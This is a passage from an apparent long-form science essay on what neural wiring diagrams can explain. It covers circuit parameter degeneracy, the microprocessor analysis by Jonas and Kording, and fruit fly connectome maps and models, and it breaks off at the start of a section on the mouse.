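A single neuron with two adjustable numbers is enough to show how this works. Suppose its firing rate, in spikes per second, is

rate = w × input − θ

where w is the strength of the synapse that brings the input and θ is the neuron's threshold, which depends on its ion channels. If the result is negative, the neuron is silent. Give neuron A a strength of 3 and a threshold of 10, and neuron B a strength of 5 and a threshold of 30. With an input of 10, A fires at 3 × 10 − 10 = 20, and B fires at 5 × 10 − 30 = 20. So does any other neuron for which θ = 10w − 20. An observer who sees only the firing rate cannot tell them apart, and one who can estimate w from the size of the synapse still has to find θ some other way.

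If a drug halves the strength of the synapse, neuron A slows to 1.5 × 10 − 10 = 5 spikes per second. Neuron B's total falls to 2.5 × 10 − 30 = −5, so it stops firing. The two neurons behaved identically until something disturbed them, and an experimenter could have used a disturbance to tell them apart. For example, raising the input from 10 to 12 would take A from 20 to 26 and B from 20 to 30. Each rise equals 2w, where w is the strength of the synapse, so the experimenter could calculate w and then the threshold.

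The real circuit has many more adjustable values than its rhythm has features, so many settings are bound to give the same rhythm. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) makes this argument and adds that perturbing the circuit can reveal differences between settings that the rhythm hides. For instance, injecting current into one neuron shifts the timing of others by an amount that depends on the connections between them. Modellers can also estimate the whole range of settings compatible with a set of recordings, rather than look for a single right one. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (2020) trained a network to do this and applied it to a version of this circuit with 31 unknown values.

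### How much real animals differ

The simulations show which settings could work, but not which ones lobsters have. Prinz and colleagues called their models semi-realistic because the neurons had no branches and the circuit lacked two of the real cell types. They also noted that a real ganglion must work under many neuromodulators, which might rule out many of the successful settings. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues compared the conclusion with their own experiments and questioned whether a database of simulations can establish how real circuits are built.

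There is some evidence from animals. Researchers have measured the same identified neurons in different individuals and found severalfold differences in the density of particular ion-channel currents, though this is much less than the range of the synapses in the models. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, cite experiments and theory indicating that neurons adjust their channels and synapses to keep their activity near a target. If so, two animals could reach the same rhythm with different combinations of channel and synapse strengths. More recent simulations agree with the original ones, but they cannot answer an objection to simulations. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), which uses a more abstract model, 7 of 15 parameters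 covered more than 94% of their permitted range even among circuits with closely matched timing.

*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) started from 100 different working models of the pyloric circuit and found that the rhythm withstood changes in synaptic conductances better than changes in intrinsic conductances, which are those of the neuron's own ion channels. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to work from wiring alone, because an electron microscope reveals least about the intrinsic conductances.

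Biologists were still able to explain the pyloric rhythm. In the successful models, the pacemaker's quick synapse onto LP tended to be strong and its slow one weak, while its slow synapse onto PY tended to be strong. Experiments had found the same pattern in real ganglia, and it is the reason LP fires before PY. The explanation holds despite large differences in the exact conductances because it depends on inhibition wearing off sooner in LP than in PY. The missing values matter far more for predicting what a drug will do to a particular lobster. Biologists worked out the explanation by recording from neurons and inactivating them one at a time, so they had more evidence than the wiring diagram alone.

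### A chip with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether a system is easy to understand when no facts about it are missing. They used the MOS 6502, a chip that ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's video game console. They were inspired by Yuri Lazebnik's 2002 essay on whether a biologist could fix a radio.

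Another group, Visual6502, had already mapped the chip much as biologists map a brain. They dissolved its casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon in 72 overlapping tiles under a light microscope, and traced the wiring using software and human labelling. This gave them a complete list of the chip's 3,510 transistors and their connections. A transistor is a switch with three terminals, one of which controls whether current passes between the other two. Since every transistor follows the same known rule, the list was enough to build a simulator that tracks every transistor and wire and runs the original games. No animal connectome has come close to supporting such a complete simulation.

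Engineers also already know how the chip works, so findings about it can be checked against their description. They understand it as a series of levels, in which transistors make up logic gates, and logic gates make up adders and registers (small stores that hold one byte each). The chip uses these parts to repeatedly read an instruction from memory, decode it and carry it out, for example by adding the contents of two registers. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the usual methods of neuroscience, applied to perfect data, would lead to anything like this description.

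The three "behaviours" were the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Nobody could play them, because the simulator was too slow and did not include the controls. The chip only started each game and ran it for ten simulated seconds.

### What each analysis found

Only one of the analyses relied on the wiring diagram. Jonas and Kording had previously written an algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their connections, and they applied it to the part of the chip that contains three registers. It found groups that make some sense to an engineer. One contained transistors that hold a bit in time with the chip's clock, others contained mostly inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 or the reverse, and another controlled the movement of data between the registers and the wires that carry it. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups do not show what a register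 is for. The analysis was modestly useful as guidance, since an engineer might have used the groups as a starting point.

Next they damaged the chip by forcing one transistor at a time permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. They called this a lesion, though it resembles a jammed switch more than a missing part. Of the transistors tested, 1,560 stopped every game when forced on, 1,565 made no difference, and 186 stopped exactly one game. Those 186 belong to adders and other general-purpose parts that one game happened to need during start-up and the others did not. The damage did stop only that game, but it would be wrong to conclude that the transistors form a Donkey Kong circuit, as a neuroscientist might if neurons gave the same result.

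Jonas and Kording then looked for transistors "tuned" to what was on the screen, as neuroscientists do with neurons in the visual system. They counted how often each transistor switched on for each brightness of the last pixel displayed. A few switched on much more often at certain brightness levels, producing neat tuning curves. The five they singled out have no direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. Their activity probably changed with the stage of the game, as did the brightness.

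### The population-style analyses

Methods that analyze many units together worked no better on the chip. In a sample of 64 transistors, very few pairs had strongly correlated activity, but the activity of the group as a whole was far from random. Recordings from real neurons show the same pattern, and neuroscientists often hope to learn from it how the neurons interact. In the chip, the pattern came from simple switches and revealed very little.

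Jonas and Kording also averaged the activity within each of several regions of the chip, as some brain recordings do. The averages had region-specific rhythms and a spread of frequencies much like a brain's. An engineer would call these rhythms by-products of the computation. To trace the flow of information between regions, they used a statistical method called Granger causality, which tests whether adding signal X's past to signal Y's own past improves a forecast of Y. This recovered some true relations, such as the influence of the instruction decoder on the chip's status bits, but missed others. The accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, affects the other registers, but the analysis found no such influence when the chip ran the game Pitfall.

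Finally, they applied dimensionality reduction, which describes the activity of many units using a few shared patterns:

activity of transistor i at time t ≈ wᵢ₁h₁(t) + wᵢ₂h₂(t) + … + wᵢ₆h₆(t)

Each h is a pattern over time, and each w is the amount of that pattern in the transistor's activity. They chose six patterns because that number gave the most readable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two patterns closely followed the chip's two-phase clock. Another followed the signal that determines whether the chip is reading from memory or writing to it. Neuroscientists would normally be pleased to find variables like these in the activity of a population of neurons, and these do matter to the chip. But knowing that the chip has a clock and sometimes writes to memory explains almost nothing about how it runs a program.

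Most of what failed in Jonas and Kording's study was not wiring-diagram analysis, although Seol and others use the study as evidence against wiring diagrams. The study also gives no reason to prefer population-level methods, but its test of them was not very demanding, as Jonas and Kording acknowledge. The six patterns came from the start-up of a single game, and the method could capture only linear relations and did not look for hierarchical structure.

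### Is the chip a fair test?

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. The article points out that a brain is highly redundant and may respond differently to the same situation, whereas a computer is meant to do the same thing every time. Jonas and Kording accept that the differences are large. For example, a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, and no engineer designed it. But they argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it is small, predictable and built from one kind of part. Redundancy also makes a lesion experiment harder to interpret on a brain than on a chip if other neurons can take over for the damaged one.

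The choice of tasks is a better reason for doubt. A microprocessor is a general-purpose machine, and a program stored outside it determines what it does during Donkey Kong. Asking which transistors matter for Donkey Kong is a bit like asking which letters of the alphabet matter for *Hamlet*. Jonas and Kording concede that the lesions would have meant more if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. They didn't run such code because neuroscientists can't do the equivalent to an animal, but neuroscientists can sometimes come close. The laser experiments on the worm's touch circuit were lesions too, and they succeeded because a light touch sets off one simple reflex. The chip experiment is a fair warning about using lesions to study complicated behaviour, but it does not show that lesions are uninformative in general.

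Engineers can understand a microprocessor from the bottom up. They can start from the transistors, build up to gates and adders, and arrive at the whole machine without any gap in the explanation. They have an advantage over biologists because people designed these levels and wrote them down. Jonas and Kording think the most obvious help to them would have been a better theory, because if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one.

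The simulator is a difficult case for Jain and Lichtman, who would count the ability to simulate a circuit and predict the effects of damage as the main part of understanding it. Visual6502's map met that standard before Jonas and Kording began, and they ran the simulator to find the effects of all 3,510 lesions. They still thought their analyses had failed to explain the chip, because they wanted the description an engineering student learns. The map allowed complete prediction but gave almost no explanation, which is a good reason to distinguish the two.

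### Asking what a part does

Better causal experiments might close some of this gap. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw on neuroscience and AI research to distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. In one of their examples, silencing a region of a zebra finch's brain immediately stops its song, but after permanent damage to that region, the song recovers. The sudden silencing disrupts downstream circuits, so its effect exaggerates what the region itself contributes.

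They recommend that researchers state which operation they think a component performs, then predict where and when disturbing it should have an effect and which quantities should stay the same. On the chip, a researcher might suspect that a small group of transistors adds two bits. She could force both inputs to 1 and check that the sum wire goes to 0 and the carry wire to 1. With one input at 1 and the other at 0, the sum should be 1 and the carry 0, and with both inputs at 0, both outputs should be 0. If the group passed, she would learn far more about it than by counting the games that failed to start.

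Jonas and Kording could have done this, since they could set any wire to any value. Suspecting an adder in the first place is harder. Proposing the experiment requires some idea of binary arithmetic and of which wires carry the bits. Two inputs give only four cases to check, but a chip with thousands of transistors contains a vast number of small groups to test for a vast number of possible operations.

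### Tests on artificial networks

Jonas and Kording proposed that neuroscientists test new methods on the microprocessor before trusting them on brains. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, agrees that the tools need testing but prefers to test them on artificial networks. An artificial network resembles a brain more closely than a chip does, and it learns its task instead of being designed to do it. If a method fails on the network, it is harder to blame the failure on an unsuitable comparison.

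The tests she reviews have had mixed results. Several groups examined how selectively single units respond to particular inputs, the artificial counterpart of the tuning curves that misled on the chip. They found that this selectivity matters much less to a network's performance than neuroscientists' interest in it would suggest, and that strong selectivity can even go with worse performance. Representational similarity analysis, a population-level method, also had trouble. It compares two systems by checking whether they treat the same pairs of inputs as alike. If a cat and a dog produce similar activity in both, and a cat and a car produce different activity in both, the two systems score as similar. Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied this method to recurrent networks, in which activity feeds back into the network over time, and found that the results partly reflected features of the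 networks that had nothing to do with their function. Certain features of how the activity changed over time gave a more consistent picture of the computation. This supports some population-level methods and is a reason not to judge them all by the results from the chip.

Researchers know how the chip works, but they usually don't know what procedure an artificial network has learned. Lindsay considers this an advantage, because an analyst who knows the answer beforehand may steer the method toward it without noticing. She proposes instead using the method to form a hypothesis about how the network works, then running an experiment on the same network that could prove the hypothesis wrong. A failed explanation is also harder to excuse. A neuroscientist with a puzzling recording can always suggest that a neuromodulator or an unrecorded part of the brain is responsible, but an artificial network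 has no unrecorded parts.

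## The fruit fly: what its maps cost and what they predicted

An adult fruit fly has about 500 times as many neurons as the worm and does much more with them. It courts, fights, grooms itself, learns smells and keeps track of which way it is facing. Fly researchers could also test what a map suggested almost at once, which gave them an advantage over the people who first mapped the worm. When the large fly maps appeared, biologists could already switch many types of neuron on or off in living flies, and they had recorded from a good number of them.

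### The maps and the labour behind them

The Janelia Research Campus, a laboratory in Virginia run by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, started its fly project in 2008. According to Janelia's *Unveiling the Biggest and Most Detailed Map of the Fly Brain Yet* (2020), Gerry Rubin, then the laboratory's director, estimated that tracing every connection by hand would take 250 people two decades, or 5,000 person-years.

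Much of the early work went into the microscopes, which took nearly a decade to refine, according to Virtual Fly Brain's *The history of fruit fly connectomics at Janelia* (2026). They shave a block of tissue with a beam of ions instead of slicing it. The original design could run for only minutes or hours, but imaging a fly brain takes months or years, and a single gap in the images can ruin the data. Google supplied the segmentation software, which Rubin thought made the project more than ten times faster.

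The first large result, in January 2020, was the "hemibrain", a map of about a third of a female fly's brain by volume. It contained 25,000 neurons and more than 20 million synapses, and covered regions for smell, memory and navigation. By then the team of tracers and proofreaders had grown to nearly 50 people. The journal paper, *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (Scheffer, Xu and colleagues, 2020), followed that September. Janelia expected to finish mapping the whole nervous system by 2022, but it took three years longer.

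*The connectome of an insect brain* (Winding, Pedigo and colleagues, 2023) presents the first complete map of an insect's brain, that of a fruit fly larva, with 3,016 neurons and 548,000 synapses. The map took 12 years, according to Live Science's *1st complete map of an insect's brain contains 3,016 neurons*. Mapping such a small brain took that long because people did most of the tracing by hand.

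In 2024 the FlyWire consortium, led from Princeton, published a map of a whole adult female fly brain, made from images that another team had already released. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024) describes how fly laboratories around the world first proofread the neurons they were interested in, and how teams at Princeton and Cambridge then did most of the rest with help from volunteers. The map has 139,255 neurons, and the consortium estimated that the proofreading took about 33 person-years. Software detected around 130 million synapses in the images, whereas Scientific American's *Largest Brain Map Ever Reveals Fruit Fly's Neurons in Exquisite Detail* gives 54.5 million, roughly the number that join two identified neurons.

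Two more maps cover the brain together with the nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) maps a female with about 160,000 neurons. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), from Janelia and its partners, maps a male. It came out first as a preprint, then in Cell in September 2026. Seven microscopes took 13 months to photograph the male's tissue, and proofreading the map took an estimated 44 person-years.

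| Map | Neurons | Synapses | Time and labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemibrain (2020) | 25,000 | more than 20 million | nearly 50 tracers and proofreaders by 2020 |
| Larval brain (2023) | 3,016 | 548,000 | 12 years |
| FlyWire female brain (2024) | 139,255 | 54.5 million | about 33 person-years of proofreading |
| Male brain and nerve cord (2026) | 166,691 | about 125 million | 13 months of imaging, 44 person-years of proofreading |

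The male map took 44 person-years of proofreading, or about half an hour per neuron at 2,000 working hours a year. Rubin's early estimate works out to about 100 hours per neuron. But the 44 person-years don't include the microscopes, the software or the previous decade of work building them.

There is much less information about money. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) names five funders of the male map, including the Wellcome Trust and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, but gives no amounts. Janelia's account of the hemibrain doesn't give a price either, so neither source offers a total to compare with the worm's estimated $5 million.

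### How complete the maps are

The male map includes nearly every neuron. Berg and colleagues matched 98.9% of the cell nuclei they detected to a proofread neuron. The map is less reliable for synapses. The software found 312 million receiving sites, but tests suggest that nearly a fifth of its detections are false and that it misses nearly a fifth of the real ones. Only 40.1% of the detected connections have a proofread neuron at both ends. Most of the others lead to small fragments that nobody has attached to a cell.

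These losses may not matter much for strong connections. If they are spread evenly, a connection with 50 detected synapses will keep about 20 and one with 30 will keep about 12, so the ratio between them stays the same. A connection with two or three synapses may disappear, but analysts often drop very weak connections anyway because some of them are errors. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* reports 2.7 million connections in the FlyWire map after such a cut, counting each connected pair of neurons once.

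### What biologists read directly from the wiring

Some findings come from comparing maps, without simulation. Berg and colleagues compared the male brain with the female maps and found 7,205 types of neuron that look the same in both sexes. Another 114 types differ in shape, 262 occur only in males and 69 only in females. The wiring of the senses and muscles is almost the same in both sexes, while the differences cluster in higher brain regions. At several points there, the same sensory information takes different routes in males and females, which may explain why they respond differently to the same smell or sight.

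Using the joined maps, Bates and colleagues also found that many behaviours do not depend on a single command centre in the brain, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. They found that circuits near the relevant body part often control these behaviours, which a map of the brain alone could hardly have shown.

Other results suggest experiments. For instance, Berg and colleagues noticed two types of neuron, DNb07 and DNp63, that run from the brain to the nerve cord. Both carry information from smell and vision toward the same muscles, but DNb07 inhibits DNp63, so the two may drive opposing actions. Nobody has tested this, but doing so would be easy because fly lines that give access to both types already exist.

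Ruchi Parekh, who led Janelia's proofreaders, described the problem that remained after the hemibrain: "The data is there. What do you do with it?" One answer was to turn the maps into working models. The theorist Larry Abbott told the Simons Foundation (2021) that the emerging connectome was helping to bring together different ways of studying the fly, including theory and recordings of activity.

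### Turning a connectome into a model

A modeller first has to convert anatomy into numbers. The simplest recipe uses the number of synapses between two neurons as the strength of their connection. The sign comes from the transmitter. Software can often guess which transmitter a neuron releases from subtle differences in how its synapses look, after training on neurons whose transmitter is already known. The total input to neuron i is then

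inputᵢ = w × Σⱼ (sⱼ × nᵢⱼ × activityⱼ)

where nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, sⱼ is +1 if j excites and −1 if it inhibits, and w is the effect of one synapse. The map gives every n and the software guesses every s, but w has to come from somewhere else.

The modeller also needs a rule for when a neuron fires. Suppose neuron C fires when its voltage rises by 7 units, and w is 0.5. Neuron A has 20 excitatory synapses onto C, and neuron B has 8 inhibitory ones. A spike from A alone adds 10 units, so C fires. If B fires at the same moment, the total is 10 − 4 = 6, and C does not fire. Repeating this calculation for every neuron, many times per simulated second, gives a model of the whole brain. Finally, the modeller has to decide which neurons to stimulate and which to treat as the output, because the wiring alone does not show that one neuron detects sugar and another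 moves the mouth.

### A whole brain with one adjustable number

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) applied this method to an early release of the FlyWire map, which had more than 125,000 neurons. They gave every neuron the same resting voltage, threshold and rate at which its voltage leaks away. Every synapse had the same strength. Neurons that release acetylcholine excited their partners, and those that release GABA or glutamate inhibited theirs.

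These are drastic simplifications. Real neurons differ in all these properties, and the model leaves out gap junctions, neuropeptides and hunger. Its neurons fire only when something excites them, whereas many real ones fire spontaneously. The team adjusted only w, choosing a value at which strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons made a motor neuron for the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, fire close to its maximum rate.

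They then used the model to study feeding. When they stimulated sugar-sensing neurons in the simulation, the model correctly identified neurons that respond to sugar in real flies and that flies need to start eating. They also activated types of neuron in the simulated feeding region one at a time, listed those that made the motor neuron fire, and compared the list with how living flies behaved when light activated the same neurons. They tested combinations of tastes too. Bitter substances discourage feeding, for example, and in the simulation the bitter-sensing neurons reduced the response to sugar.

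The second behaviour was grooming, in which a fly cleans its antennae with its front legs when something disturbs them. Stimulating the antennae's touch-sensitive neurons in the model activated a small set of neurons that matched a grooming circuit biologists had already worked out. The model also described how that circuit responds to different kinds of touch-sensitive neuron.

About nine in ten of the predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check agreed with experiments, which is remarkable for a model with one adjustable number and much better than standard assumptions did for the worm's head. It is less clear how hard the predictions were, because most concern whether a neuron responds or has an effect, rather than how strongly it fires. If 80 out of 100 neuron types have no effect on feeding, someone who always guesses "no effect" will be right 80% of the time. A fair judgment therefore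 depends on how well the model does with the neurons that do have an effect. The tests with light are the most convincing because they include such neurons.

The choice of behaviours also helped, because the routes from taste neurons to the proboscis are short and the response is fast and fairly automatic. Nobody has shown that the same model would do as well for behaviours that depend on memory or mood.

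### Training the missing numbers on a task

The motion-detecting part of the fly's visual system needs a different approach because its computation depends on timing. A circuit can tell which way an edge is moving by comparing the light at one point with the light at a neighbouring point a moment earlier. Suppose the signal from the left point is delayed by 20 milliseconds. The two signals will then arrive together if an edge takes 20 milliseconds to move from the left point to the right one, but not if it moves the other way. A connectome does not show some of the neuron properties that determine which signals are delayed.

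Lappalainen and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used training to find those properties. They took the wiring of 64 cell types from partial reconstructions of the visual system and repeated it across the eye, which gave roughly 45,000 simulated neurons. All neurons of one type shared the same properties, and all connections between the same two types shared the same strength per synapse, so the model had only 734 adjustable numbers. They then trained it, like any artificial network, to estimate motion in film clips. Training could change those numbers but could not add a connection or turn excitation into inhibition.

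The team trained the model without recordings from flies, then compared it with recordings and found agreement with 26 earlier studies. For example, the model's T4 and T5 neurons responded selectively to the direction of motion, T4 for bright edges and T5 for dark ones, as they do in real flies. Biologists had spent decades discovering these responses, which the model reproduced from the wiring and a task.

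The team trained 50 versions of the model from different starting points. Some reached similar scores on the motion task but had different activity in particular cell types. Versions that did the task better also tended to match real neurons better, so the team could choose between them by task score, without looking at the recordings. But a good score did not guarantee a match. *FlyHack*, which examined this model, found the same disagreement between versions.

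Lappalainen and colleagues also tested their method on artificial networks whose true activity they knew, and it worked better when each unit had few connections. Fly neurons connect to only a small fraction of the others, so each missing connection rules out many possible explanations. The worm's nerve ring is a harder case because it is densely cross-connected.

The 26 studies also show how much biologists already knew. Lappalainen and colleagues had to choose the task, and they chose motion detection because earlier experiments had shown that these neurons detect motion. Training the same wiring to recognise shapes would also have produced a model and predictions, but the predictions would probably have been wrong.

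### The compass

The fly's sense of direction is the best example of a connectome contributing to an explanation, but that explanation began with research on rats, long before the fly's brain was mapped. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers found neurons in the rat's brain that fire only when its head points in a particular direction. *A model of the neural basis of the rat's sense of direction* (Skaggs et al., 1995) proposed that these neurons work as if arranged in a ring.

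A ring with eight positions, one for every 45 degrees, illustrates the theory. The neurons at each position excite their close neighbours and, through other cells, inhibit all the others. Activity then gathers into a single "bump", because the inhibition suppresses any second one. The bump stays where it is when the animal stands still, even in the dark, so the ring stores the direction. To update the stored direction, the theory adds two more sets of neurons. Each receives a copy of the bump and sends its output one position along the ring, one set clockwise and the other anticlockwise. If the bump is at 90 degrees and the animal turns clockwise, the clockwise set becomes more active and excites the neurons at 135 degrees, which moves the bump there.

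In flies the neurons are physically arranged in a circle, whereas in rats the ring was only a way of drawing the model. Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, held a fly's head still under a microscope while the fly walked on a floating ball surrounded by a screen. They recorded from neurons in the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of the brain. A single bump of activity moved around the doughnut as the fly turned. In darkness the bump still followed the turns but gradually drifted from the right direction.

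Two years later, Kim and colleagues used light to create a second bump elsewhere on the ring, and the original one disappeared, as the theory predicts. That year, two other groups recorded from neurons whose branches are displaced along the ring and found that these neurons respond to both direction and turning. By 2017 biologists had good evidence for the main parts of the theory, including the neurons that push the bump, though they still had no synapse-level map of the circuit.

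*A connectome of the Drosophila central complex* (Hulse et al., 2021) used the hemibrain to trace the compass and the surrounding navigation circuits, and found the displaced connections that the theory predicted. The map also refined the theory by showing that much of the inhibition comes from one type of neuron, called Δ7, and is strongest on the far side of the ring from the bump. The simplest versions of the theory spread inhibition evenly. Quanta Magazine's *New Brain Maps Can Predict Behaviors* reports that the work turned up dozens of new neuron types and circuits that seem to help the fly navigate.

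One of these downstream circuits shows what the map could add. Wind can push a fly sideways, so it does not always travel in the direction it is facing. *Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation* (Lyu, Abbott and Maimon, 2022) combined recordings with the hemibrain's wiring to explain how the fly finds its direction of travel. If a bump of activity has the shape of a cosine wave, its position can stand for a direction and its height for a speed. Adding two such waves gives a third, which represents the sum of the two movements. For example, a fly moving north at 3 units and east at 4 units is travelling at 5 units, about 53 degrees east of north. In the brain, several groups of neurons hold shifted copies of the compass bump, and each copy grows or shrinks with the fly's speed in one direction. Another set of neurons adds the copies together. The wiring showed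 how far each copy is shifted.

A biologist can state this account in a few sentences, and it makes definite predictions about what happens when someone disturbs a group of neurons. It meets the explanation test about as well as the account of the worm's touch circuit does, and it explains a much less obvious computation.

### How much the maps owed to earlier knowledge

All three successes relied on knowledge that did not come from a connectome. Shiu and colleagues knew which neurons taste sugar and which one extends the proboscis. Lappalainen and colleagues knew what the circuit was for. The compass researchers had a theory from the 1990s and recordings that already supported it, so they knew to look for a ring with displaced connections. Jonas and Kording's analyses of the microprocessor lacked this kind of idea.

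It is hard to say what biologists would have concluded about the compass from its wiring alone. They would have noticed the circular arrangement and probably guessed that it represents something cyclical, but that could be a direction, a time of day or a phase of walking. Even with the right theory, they would still have had to explain how the real ring works, because it is uneven, while textbook rings are perfectly regular and need finely adjusted connections. Duan, Dong and Fiete (2025), in *From synapses to dynamics*, found settings for each cell type that made a model with the real wiring work as a compass, but they found them by training the model to behave like one.

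The 44 person-years spent on the male map don't include decades of experiments on taste, vision and navigation, without which the map would have been far less useful. But many of those experiments would have happened anyway, and the map makes each of them more valuable.

### When wiring is enough to predict activity

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, asked how much a connectome can tell a modeller in principle. They studied simulated networks, in which they knew the right answer. One network, the "teacher", stood for the real brain. A second one, the "student", stood for the model. Both had exactly the same connections, but the student did not know the properties of the teacher's neurons. In simplified form, each neuron follows the rule

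activityᵢ = f(gᵢ × Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ activityⱼ + bᵢ)

Here W is the table of connection strengths, which the student already has. The gain gᵢ determines how strongly neuron i reacts to its input, and bᵢ determines how easily it becomes active. The student has to learn these two numbers for every neuron. In a network of 300 neurons, it has up to 90,000 connection strengths and has to learn only 600 numbers.

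Beiran and Litwin-Kumar trained student networks to produce the same overall output as a teacher network. The students succeeded, but their individual neurons often behaved quite differently from the teacher's. In networks with many loops, small differences in the neurons feed back into the activity and grow. The crab's stomach circuit has the same problem, since many different settings produce the same rhythm.

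When the researchers also trained the student to match the recorded activity of a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of its other neurons came to match the teacher's too. The number of neurons to record depends mainly on how many independent patterns the network's activity contains, and much less on how many neurons it has. A network of 10,000 neurons whose activity combines ten patterns might need recordings from a few dozen. This fails without the connectome, because a student whose connections are also set by training can match the recorded neurons perfectly and still be wrong about all the others. The theory can also suggest which neurons would be most informative to record.

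This fits the results from animals fairly well. Creamer and colleagues needed recordings from stimulated worms before they could predict much from the worm's wiring. Shiu and colleagues did not need such recordings for the fly, perhaps because the paths from its taste neurons to its proboscis are short and contain few important loops. Berg and colleagues report that information in the fly flows mostly from senses to muscles. Lappalainen and colleagues trained their model on a task instead of using recordings, and reduced the number of unknowns by giving all cells of the same type the same properties.

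The theory still understates how hard real brains are to model. The student has every connection strength exactly right and uses the same kind of equation as the teacher. A modeller working from the male map has about 40% of the detected connections and can only guess the right equation.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

If a connectome can drive a simulated brain, the next step is to give that brain a simulated body. In 2026 Eon Systems announced that it had done this with a fly, and its representatives spoke of "brain uploading". The company published no paper, preprint or code, according to a reviewer of a study the announcement prompted. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) responded by building something that could not be an upload.

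The researchers simulated the worm's 302 neurons and connected them to a detailed model of a fly's body. They set the strength of each connection between neurons from its synapse count, and its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from its neurotransmitter. The body had 148 sensors that measured the angles and movements of its legs and trunk. The researchers wired these sensors at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, so a worm's smell neuron might receive the angle of a fly's knee. An artificial neural network translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the six legs. The researchers trained only this network, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it whenever the simulated legs moved like those of real flies.

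The model walked very realistically, with the right joint angles and coordination between legs. But a worm has no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than the worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues conclude that the model "teaches us nothing about either animal".

It is easy to see how this could happen. Suppose a knee should swing as A cos(ωt − φ), where A is the size of the swing, ω its speed and φ its timing. A bit of trigonometry gives

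A cos(ωt − φ) = (A cos φ) cos ωt + (A sin φ) sin ωt

So any source of two rhythmic signals, cos ωt and sin ωt, can drive the knee, whether it is a worm, a fly or a pair of pendulums. The translator needs to learn only two numbers. In the sphinx, the worm's neurons had a rhythm partly because the walking legs kept sending them rhythmic signals. Real legs are more complicated, but the actual translator was also far more powerful than one that learns only two numbers.

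The three reviewers, whose reports appear with the paper, mostly agreed with its warning but not with all of its reasoning. Brunton and colleagues claim that a randomly connected network would have done just as well as the worm's connectome, but they did not try one. One reviewer asked them to test this by shuffling or replacing the connectome. Another pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so their wiring may have supplied a useful rhythm, in which case the model would not be entirely meaningless. The third asked how anyone would have recognised the problem if the researchers had used a fly's connectome and attached the sensors correctly. This question is the hardest, because such a model would look credible and walk just as well.

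The first reviewer also thought the criticism applied to much published work, not only to Eon. A model with many trained parameters can reproduce a short stretch of behaviour even if its biological parts contribute nothing. The virtual worm from Hiroshima had the same weakness.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from emulation, which matches them through the same internal causes. Walking is an output, so it can be evidence of simulation but cannot establish emulation. To test whether the causes are the same, a researcher has to interfere with them. She could silence one type of neuron in the model, silence the same type in a living fly, and compare how their walking changes. This comparison would be impossible for the sphinx, because no worm neuron corresponds to any part of a fly.

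The models of feeding and motion look much better by this standard. Shiu and colleagues read out the activity of the proboscis motor neuron directly, without a trained translator between the brain and the proboscis, and tested their predictions by switching on the corresponding neurons in flies. Lappalainen and colleagues did train their model, but they compared individual cell types with recordings that were not used in training. Brunton and her colleagues do not reject connectome models. Some of them also worked on *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking* (2025), which uses the fly's wiring to look for the source of its walking rhythm.

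### The fly on the three tests

The fly's maps have clearly been useful for guiding research. Researchers have used them to choose which neurons to test for a role in feeding, to find circuits around the compass that nobody had looked for, and to identify where male and female brains differ. Most of this happened within six years of the hemibrain, so a forty-year wait like the worm's is not a normal part of learning from a map.

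Prediction has worked better in the fly than in the worm, at least for short pathways from the senses to the muscles and for a visual system whose purpose biologists already knew. No model has forecast the activity of the whole fly brain during ordinary behaviour. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's work suggests that such a model would need recordings of neural activity as well as wiring, though recordings from a manageable number of neurons might be enough.

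The compass passes the explanation test, and so do parts of the circuits for feeding and grooming. These are small regions of a large brain. In each, researchers had a good idea of the computation before they looked at the synapses, and they used the map to check that idea and to see how the neurons carry out the computation. For most of the 11,691 cell types in the male map, they have no such idea yet.

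## The mouse: one cubic millimetre, and the price of the whole brain

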